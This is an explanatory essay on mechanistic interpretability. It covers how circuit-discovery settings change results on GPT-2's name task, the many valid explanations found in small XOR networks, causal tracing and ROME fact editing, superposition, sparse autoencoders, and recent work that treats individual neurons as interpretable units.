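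The score even depends on when the averaging is done. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (50% + 200%) / 2, or 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which Miller and colleagues found gives substantially lower scores on the real data. Averaging first also hides the variation between sentences. The middle half of the individual scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit doesn't match the model on many individual sentences even though it does on average.

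The settings also affect which heads a researcher finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran GPT-2 small on altered sentences and restored one head's original output at a time. They detected only one of the three name movers when they changed the second "John" to "Mary", but when they instead changed the two names in the first clause, they detected all three with almost every version of the method.

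Measuring probability instead of the logit difference can hide negative heads. After the second "John" was changed to "Mary", the probability of the original answer averaged only 0.03. Restoring a negative head could therefore lower it by at most 0.03, and measuring probability missed one of the two negative heads. The logit difference has no lower limit, and measuring it revealed both. Zhang and Nanda also tried adding random noise to the second "John", but this disrupted the mechanism they were trying to study. The name movers normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name, but with the noise they divided it almost evenly between the two names. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names and measuring the logit difference.

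Some choices are better than others, but Miller and colleagues point out that some also change what the circuit has to explain. Two tests can therefore require different circuits without either test being wrong. Setting a head's output to zero also removes information shared by all the test sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next. A circuit that passes this test must include the parts that make the model output a name. Replacing the head's output with its average over sentences with three names preserves that information, so the circuit only has to explain which name the model chooses.

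Miller and colleagues confirmed this on tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms, so the correct circuits were known. In one model, one connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting it to zero broke the model, but substituting its value from another input changed nothing, so whether the connection belongs in the correct circuit depends on the kind of ablation. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make errors on these models, but all three scored perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to run the search and to define the correct circuit.

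The choice of sentences also matters, even in larger models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for the name circuit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is about sixty times the size of GPT-2 small. On a scale where 1 would match the full model, a circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.93 on such sentences but 0.63 on sentences with three people.

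### Fifteen thousand ways to look for one circuit

These studies mostly varied one or two choices at a time. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven together, again on GPT-2 small and the name task. These were the search method, the kind of ablation, the altered sentences that supply replacement activations, the measure of success, the threshold for circuit size, the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from published software, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the rest no circuit met the size rule.

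The circuits had very little in common. Mahale measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either, and the median overlap across all pairs was about 4%. Two circuits of 200 connections each would have this overlap if they shared 15 connections (15/385).

Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement like one a company might file under the EU AI Act's documentation requirements. Each statement described the circuit's size and whether most of it lay in early, middle or late layers. The two statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, which attributed the behaviour to early layers and many components, made up 41.1% of the total. The next most common, which attributed it to late layers and few components, made up 28.5%. Even Mahale's most lenient standard for an official filing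 would require one statement to account for at least 80%.

No single choice caused the disagreement. Using the same measure of success reduced it most, but statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs. Changing the random seed, which here only selected the test sentences, made almost no difference.

Circuit size accounts for much of the headline figure. The model has 32,491 connections, and the circuits contained between 10 and 10,000 of them. All 2,067 circuits of the largest size led to the same statement, which must be the early-layer one, given the counts. Among circuits of equal size, statements differed in 27% of pairs. For random circuits of the same sizes, the figure was 42%, so the searches did find something real about the model. Mahale reports this comparison prominently and warns against concluding from the study that discovered circuits are no better than random ones.

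The two most common statements also conflict less than they seem to. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the duplicate-token heads are in the first and fourth layers and the name movers are in the tenth and eleventh. A very small circuit might include only the last steps, a very large one might be mostly earlier components, and both could be partly right. A statement that names only one part of the network would be misleading whichever part it named. Still, 27% is a lot of disagreement between two analysts who used the same tools on the same model and found circuits of the same size.

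The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale does not claim that the result holds for larger models. A repetition on Pythia-160M was planned but had not been run when the paper appeared. The surviving circuits are also unevenly spread across the four measures of success. The size rule removed almost none of the combinations for one measure but between 63% and 78% for each of the others, so that one measure supplied just over half of the circuits instead of a quarter.

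### Different circuits or different mechanisms

Two circuits can share few connections and still describe the same computation, much as two incomplete maps can show different streets of one city. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models the task of continuing a token sequence repeated from earlier in the prompt, and searched for the circuits involved. Some prompts used common tokens and others rare ones. Running each search three times gave 75 circuits.

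The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but connections that appeared only in the rare-token circuits also helped with common tokens, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same group of tokens returned different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable subsets of the network. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to use two separate mechanisms, and the tests distinguished the two.

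Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* are not interchangeable, because they get different sentences right. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, almost exactly the rate expected from their accuracy if their successes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.015.

This answer is only partly convincing. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, no better than guessing, and circuits of ten connections made up a third of the sample. Circuits that can't do the task will get different sentences right, whether or not the working ones describe different mechanisms. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time and also had a kappa close to zero, but at that accuracy kappa depends on a few errors, some of which the ablation itself may cause.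 Mahale's figures do show that one circuit can't replace another on a particular sentence. Showing that the mechanisms differ would require tests like those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who moved connections and activations from one condition to another.

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed how common the tokens were and kept the search method fixed, while Mahale changed the method, so both results could hold. Either way, an analyst who has found one circuit should not call it the circuit for the task. The next section uses a much smaller network to examine whether the tests could single out one explanation even in principle.

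One practical response is to run the search many times and report what recurs. *CIRCUS* (2026) does this across different settings and sorts connections into a stable core, a part that depends on the settings, and noise. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit will not change when someone adds or removes a few examples. These methods fit a wider call for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and could prove wrong, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Recurrence is not proof, because settings that share a flaw can produce the same mistake. A connection that appears under every setting is a good candidate for a part of the mechanism, but someone still has to find out what it does, as Wang and colleagues did for the S-inhibition heads.

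## A network small enough to list every explanation

GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections can form more than 10^9,780 different subsets. Nobody can test them all, so the studies of the name task could not establish whether only one explanation would pass the usual tests. In February 2025, Maxime Méloux and three co-authors tested every candidate explanation for networks small enough to make this possible. The networks had only a few neurons and no attention heads, and they learned simple logical functions such as XOR.

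XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to build it from simpler operations, including

XOR(A, B) = (A or B) and not (A and B)

XOR(A, B) = (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas are right for all four possible inputs, so a researcher can't tell from a network's outputs which one it uses, if either, and has to look at the steps between input and output. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value uniquely. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests. XOR suits this question because a researcher can run every input, so if several explanations pass, it isn't for lack of data.

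### Starting from the circuit or from the algorithm

An explanation of this kind consists of an algorithm and a claim about where in the network each step happens. Researchers can start with the location by finding a circuit that reproduces the output and then working out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did for the name task. Or they can start with candidate algorithms, such as the two formulas above, and search the network for activations that behave like the algorithms' intermediate results.

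Both are easy to try on an invented network with two hidden neurons, h1 and h2:

h1 = max(0, A + B)

h2 = max(0, A + B − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

where an output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| A | B | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who starts from the circuit will notice that h1 is positive when A or B is 1, and h2 is positive when both are, which matches the first formula. But h1 also equals the number of ones in the input, so one could equally say that the network counts the ones and subtracts two if there are two.

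Someone who starts from an algorithm needs to test whether the network carries it out. The usual test comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system at a high level. As *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes it, every intervention on the system must have the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. In practice, researchers mostly use interchange interventions, which patch values computed from another input into both the network and the algorithm.

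Suppose the hypothesis is that h1 holds the value of "A or B". Run the network on (0, 0), but give h1 the value it has on (1, 1), which is 2. The output becomes 2 − 0 = 2, which counts as 1. Now do the same to the first formula: "A or B" becomes 1, "A and B" stays 0, and the result is 1. The two agree. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps on which they agree:

IIA = (swaps where network and algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tested)

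There are four inputs to run and four to take the value from, which makes 16 swaps. The IIA is 16/16, or 100%. If we had guessed that h1 holds "A and not B", from the second formula, the IIA would have been 10/16, or 62.5%. So the test does reject wrong guesses, but it can't distinguish "A or B" from the count of ones, because both score 100%. The count separates 1 from 2, but in this network that difference never changes whether the output is read as 0 or 1.

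### What the enumeration found

In the 2025 study's main XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the output perfectly. Each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, making about 45,500 pairs of a circuit and an interpretation. When the search started from algorithms instead, with only two candidates, there were still 159 minimal mappings onto the network that passed the causal test perfectly.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because the whole network always reproduces its own output and adding a useless neuron to a perfect circuit usually gives another perfect circuit. Preferring the smallest circuits excludes these padded versions, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards for the field, points out that many incompatible circuits remained even after selecting for both faithfulness and minimality. Its example has two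 minimal explanations that are mirror images. If a network contains two identical neurons and either one is enough, each gives a minimal circuit, and simplicity gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size. Between the smallest and largest networks, the median went from 38 to 910,000 by one measure and from 8 to 3,700 by another. The counts fell when a network had to learn several logical functions at once, presumably because this left fewer parts free to duplicate one another. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so the ambiguity is not limited to logic tasks.

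### When the mapping does the work

The invented network keeps each intermediate result in a single neuron, but trained networks often spread one over several. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that has to represent whether two numbers, x1 and x2, are equal. One neuron computes max(0, x1 − x2) and another computes max(0, x2 − x1). The numbers are equal exactly when the two activations are equal, so the answer depends on both neurons. To test an algorithm on such a network, a researcher needs a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even if two models agree under every intervention, their agreement may not show where in the network each variable is.

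Philosophers faced the question of which mappings should count when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Early answers required only some mapping from the system's states to the computation's. Because of objections known as triviality arguments, many philosophers came to think this requirement was far too easy to satisfy.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for neural networks. An invertible function, called an alignment map, converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, and the researcher assigns some of these to each variable of the algorithm. An interchange intervention then swaps those numbers and converts the list back into activations. If the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs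 the task.

The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, though they note that the third can fail. Roughly, the second means that the map can identify the input from the activations, however obscurely the network encodes it. The map itself can then compute whatever the algorithm would have computed, and the third assumption guarantees that the result can be converted back into activations that produce the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and the proof doesn't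 show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

Their experiments show that one often can. They trained alignment maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the name task and an algorithm that records only the order in which the names appear. With a flexible enough map, the IIA was 100% even for models whose parameters were still random. Those models can't do the task, so the fifth assumption didn't hold. A perfect score from such a map is therefore no evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

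Restricting the maps to linear ones, which here can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, gives more believable results. In the largest model, their success roughly followed the model's progress on the task during training. But the restriction also changes the conclusions. In a small network that judged whether two pairs each contained equal items or each contained unequal items, linear maps had much less success in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would suggest that the separate comparisons are no longer there. Non-linear maps found them in every layer. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards the linear account in the name task but cannot justify this formally. Linear maps have also misled researchers. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that maps combining a rotation with a further linear step could link unrelated features, so that the gender of a sentence's subject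 seemed to control whether its verb was singular or plural.

A better safeguard is to test the map on new material. The perfect scores on the name task came from new sentences with familiar names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names that were not used in training, the IIA was low. Geiger and colleagues also think generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach questions about which mappings to allow. Such tests make it harder for a false explanation to pass, although two explanations could still both generalise.

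### Finding a circuit and finding the smallest one

Each extra neuron doubles the number of subsets to check, so listing them all soon becomes impossible. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined whether a more efficient search could avoid this. They proved that, for networks made of MLP layers, it is NP-hard to find a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on even one input. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a circuit that matches the network on all inputs belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder still. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be within a fixed factor of the smallest size.

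These are worst-case results. They show that no efficient method works on every network, if the standard assumptions of complexity theory are right, but not how long the search takes on a typical trained network. Training might produce a structure that makes circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary.

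Adolfi and colleagues also identify an easier goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be necessary for doing so. One can find such a circuit by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The circuit may still include any number of unnecessary neurons. They suspect that automatic search methods, which also tend to remove components one by one, mostly find circuits of this kind. That would help explain why the results of these methods vary so much with the settings.

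The computational difficulty is separate from the lack of a unique answer. A perfect circuit in the XOR network is easier to find because there are 85 of them. But in a larger network, finding the smallest perfect circuit or checking that the list is complete takes a lot of computation.

### Whether the ambiguity carries over to language models

The XOR results prove that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but explanations of a large language model may not be equally ambiguous. XOR has only four inputs and a one-digit output, so there are few ways to rule out a wrong explanation. A language model produces a whole next-token distribution for every prompt, which provides many more. Among the small networks, those that learned more tasks had fewer explanations, and larger ones had more. Language models learn many tasks but are also enormously larger, and the small-network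 results don't show which effect would be stronger.

Studies of real models suggest that much of the ambiguity remains. Mahale's circuits for the name task barely overlapped, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found separate groups of neurons that could each change a model's answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different circuits may reflect one mechanism, but they also cite work on Llama-2 7B in which several interchangeable pathways produced the answer in parallel.

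*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves mathematically that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. Each component adds a contribution to the output, and a large network has so many subsets of components that some very different ones must have nearly equal totals. For example, if three components contribute 5, 3 and 2, the first alone equals the other two together. If the right token leads by a comfortable margin, small differences between the totals won't change the answer. The argument is convincing for outputs, but if two subsets have the same total, patching a component inside each may still have different effects, so stricter causal tests might separate them.

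*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an explanation as a simplified model used to answer a chosen set of questions about the network, such as what happens to the output after a particular swap. Adding questions can reduce the number of explanations that give correct answers to all of them, but cannot increase it. Interchange interventions are a stricter test than checking whether a circuit reproduces the output, yet all 159 mappings in the XOR network passed them. Nobody knows in advance which further interventions would distinguish between these mappings.

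Some of the variation in larger models arises simply because researchers estimate circuits from a limited sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt separately. Across prompts, the standard deviation was often about half the mean, and with the quick approximation that many searches use it often exceeded the mean. They then repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the prompts. Two of the resulting circuits overlapped by only 56% on average across three models and three tasks, by the same measure that Mahale used. The circuits varied more in Llama-3.2-1B than in the smaller GPT-2.

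Méloux and colleagues note that more prompts or better approximations might reduce the variation, so they do not treat it as proof that no unique circuit exists. They recommend that researchers report the overlap between resamples, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 80%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from an experiment in which standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The paper recommends also running each method on a randomised copy of the network, and reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general.

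One could also argue that an explanation's usefulness matters more than its uniqueness. Any of the 85 circuits predicts the XOR network's output, and a physicist can describe the same gas by its temperature or its molecules. I think that comparison is limited, though, because explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on other inputs.

 

The claims a researcher can justify therefore depend on the purpose. If patching a neuron changes the answer, that effect is real whichever explanation is right. To claim that the neuron computes "A or B", the researcher also needs tests that rule out the alternative explanations.

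## How a model recalls a fact, and which units carry it

The prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" does not contain the word "Seattle", so no attention head can copy the answer from the context the way the name movers copy "Mary". The network's parameters have to supply it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.

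Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model retrieves such a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a kind of patching that runs the network three times:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the residual stream at every position after every layer.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. In GPT-J, the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
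3. Run the noisy version once more, replace the stream at one position and layer with the saved one, and see how much of the probability returns.

The gain in the last run is the indirect effect of the restored state:

indirect effect = p(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − p(Seattle | noise)

If it is large, that one state carries enough information to recover the answer while the subject's tokens are still corrupted.

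Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream after layer 15 at the subject's last token (the "le" of "Needle") recovered 8.7 points. States just before the prediction also had large effects, as expected, since the network has nearly finished computing the answer there. The site in the middle layers, several tokens before the answer, was a new finding. Restoring MLP outputs at that site recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

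In a further test, the researchers restored a state in an early layer but held the later MLP layers at their corrupted values. Restoring the state then lost its effect, so the middle MLP layers must be essential to processing the subject. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers respond to a subject by adding what the model has learned about it to the stream, and that attention heads in later layers copy this information to the end of the prompt.

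Causal tracing is less precise than a single layer number suggests, because researchers restore several adjacent layers at once, five by default in the work of Hase and colleagues. The noise the method adds can also disrupt the mechanism under study, as it did on the name task.

### Editing the fact

If a middle MLP layer stores the fact, changing that layer should change what the model recalls. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats an MLP layer as a lookup table. The key is the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is what the layer then adds to the residual stream. A matrix W, made up of the fixed vectors that the neurons write, turns the key into the value.

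To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes a key k\* for "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts that end with those words. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" without changing its predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. Finally it changes W so that k\* produces v\*. In a simplified case, in which every key has length 1 and keys spread evenly in all directions, the layer's new output for any key k is

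new output = W·k + (k\*·k) × (v\* − W·k\*)

For the Space Needle's own key, k\*·k is 1 and the output is v\*. A key at right angles to k\* gives 0, so its output stays the same, and a key with an overlap of 0.1 has its output shifted by a tenth of the full change. The real method also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to steer the change away from directions that many keys share.

After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the target answer 99.8% of the time on 10,000 records from a standard test, up from 22.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did about as well on this measure (99.6%). On a harder set of false statements, Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits carried over to new wordings and mostly left answers about other subjects unchanged, while earlier methods did only one of the two. These results looked like good evidence that the researchers had found where the model stores facts.

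### Where tracing points and where editing works

Hase and colleagues noticed a gap in this argument. Tracing results averaged over many facts pointed to the layers that ROME edits, but results for individual facts often did not. Of the 652 facts they traced in GPT-J, many seemed to be in layers 1–3 or 16–20. ROME and a related method edit within layers 4–9, but their edits still succeeded.

The researchers scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that takes "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.97 scores 0.95/0.98, or 97%. If the best place to edit a fact were the layer where tracing finds it, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 would be easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success at layer 6 was −0.13, so these facts were very slightly harder to edit, and at most other layers the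 correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

This result partly reflects how well ROME works. It averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The result still counts against the assumption, because if an edit had to replace the stored fact, it should have failed in layers where the fact was not stored.

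Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task in four ways to bring it closer to tracing, for instance by erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing best predicted editing success when the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject, which is nearly what tracing does. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

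Both findings can be true because layers add to a common stream. Suppose the layers that hold the original fact give "Seattle" a lead of 3 over "Paris". An edit in some other layer that adds 8 in favour of "Paris" will reverse the answer, even if the original contribution doesn't change. So a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that it supplied the answer before the edit.

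It is also unclear whether the edit changes a fact. Someone who learns that Canada has a new capital will also change their answer when asked which country that city is the capital of. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested ROME on such reversals and on synonyms in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B. In both models, the scores were much lower than for the edited statement itself. The same method could make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache. It could also make the model write "is" after "The authors near the taxi drivers", which is a change in grammar rather than in a fact. The paper describes what the edits change as "at-times brittle patterns of token expression".

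A model may also have learned a fact but fail to recall it from a particular prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, describe a model that completes "The capital of X is" correctly but fails after "The capital of X:". They trained one model on facts in five such forms and another on the same facts only as plain statements. Both models then learned new facts only as plain statements. They recalled the new facts almost equally well from statements, but differed sharply on the other forms. Changing the internal state just before the answer could enable or prevent retrieval of a fact the model had already learned.

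Saying that a fact is stored in a particular layer combines several claims that need separate tests. Restoring a state can bring back an answer, and changing a layer can override one. Neither result shows that the layer holds the only copy of the fact, or that the model would use that layer if the question were worded differently. A layer is also a coarse unit, since each one in GPT-J contains thousands of neurons that take part in other predictions too.

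### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The next step is to ask which neurons in the layer carry the fact. For years most researchers thought finding them was hopeless, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An observer can't tell from the neuron's activity alone which of these set it off.

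The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network fits in more concepts than neurons by giving each concept a direction, a particular pattern of activation across many neurons, and letting the directions overlap. Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Take three concepts, A, B and C, and point them 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The numbers in brackets are the activations of the two neurons when only that concept is present. If several concepts are present, the activations are the sum of their patterns. To read a concept back, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's pattern and adds the products.

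| Present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer ignores negative readings, it recovers any single concept perfectly. When two concepts occur together, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. This tradeoff is worthwhile when concepts are rare. If each one occurs independently on one token in a thousand, about three tokens in a thousand contain one of them, but only about three in a million contain two. However, the first neuron's activation changes for all three concepts, so that neuron is hard to interpret on its own.

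Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Two neurons could represent two concepts along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons then respond to both concepts, but the directions are at right angles, so each concept can be read without interference from the other. This is not superposition, because there are as many neurons as concepts.

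Bricken and colleagues give another example of how training can favour a mixed neuron. A network has one neuron that is either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with its own correct token. If the neuron turns on only for the first situation, the network can predict that token with certainty, but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron turns on for two of the situations, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Training to reduce the loss therefore produces a neuron that responds to two unrelated situations.

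### Learning a dictionary of features

If concepts are directions rather than neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns them from recorded activations. It has an entry, called a feature, for each direction it learns, and usually many more features than the layer has neurons. Given a list of activations x, it computes a strength f(i) for every feature, setting negative values to zero, and then rebuilds x from the features' directions d(i):

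x ≈ b + f(1)·d(1) + f(2)·d(2) + …

where b is a constant list of numbers. Training reduces the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty does important work. In the example above, the activations (0.5, 0.87) could come from A and B at strength 1, but also from A and B at strength 2 with C at strength 1. The penalty makes the autoencoder prefer the first reading, with fewer active features.

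Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded lists of activations. They trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features and concentrated on one with 4,096. Many of its features were much easier to describe than the neurons. The team left open whether the network is made of such features or they are just a convenient description after the fact.

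A transcoder imitates an MLP layer by learning to produce the layer's outputs from its inputs, using a small set of active features (nuppal, 2026, *Tracing Feature Circuits*). Researchers can then replace the layer with the transcoder and follow one feature's effect on the next. Many attribution graphs, which map what influenced a particular output token, are built from such replacements.

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder by inserting its reconstruction into the model and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a single autoencoder, among the best of that time, usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit requires replacements at many layers, which could do more damage. The estimate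 extrapolates from curves that relate loss to training computation, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that the right curve is usually hard to find. The autoencoders it concerns are also now two years old.

Bushnaq argues more broadly that the usual way of reporting the damage hides how severe it is. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because loss gets harder to reduce as it falls. An autoencoder could miss most of what a model has learned and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a nat.

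The other difficulty is that features can look meaningful even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the largest model, descriptions of features from the random network scored about as well as those from the trained one. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random vectors in place of tokens, the scores fell nearly to chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

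A random network preserves some of the structure of its input. If a word always enters as the same vector, it produces a consistent pattern that an autoencoder can find. The features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, and unlike those in the trained network, they did not become more varied in later layers. So autoencoders do find something extra in trained models, but the standard scores don't measure it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists similar false positives for several other methods, including some that rely on causal tests.

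### The return to neurons

Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder studies an approximation of the network. In 2026 several groups argued that the original neurons are good enough, and that researchers had given up on them too early.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by treating each entry of an MLP layer's output as a unit. Each entry sums contributions from all the layer's neurons, so it doesn't correspond to a single neuron. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, they needed about a hundredth as many units for a circuit of the same quality.

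They also changed how they ranked the units. Their method multiplies each activation by its estimated effect on the output, holding the network's non-linear steps at the values recorded for the prompt, much as the decomposition of a logit holds the normalisation fixed. The task was to choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness when the rest were set to their average activations. This closed the gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders, and neurons have no reconstruction error.

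*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative has two poles. About 7% more have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

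Cammarata attributes most of the apparent muddle to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These triggers would seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but following its training reveals a single job that spread. This explanation is persuasive for that neuron, though it relies heavily on what counts as a single job. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on that choice and on how many weak activations are counted.

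The essay argues that the classic examples from image models were misread too. It attributes the hard-to-interpret late layers of InceptionV1, an early and much-studied network, to faults in the architecture. Once the faults were fixed, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, and smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reaches the opposite conclusion about AlexNet, another image model, where directions computed from the activations as a whole explained the network better than single neurons did. AlexNet is also an old design, so both could be right about the networks they studied.

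In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others.

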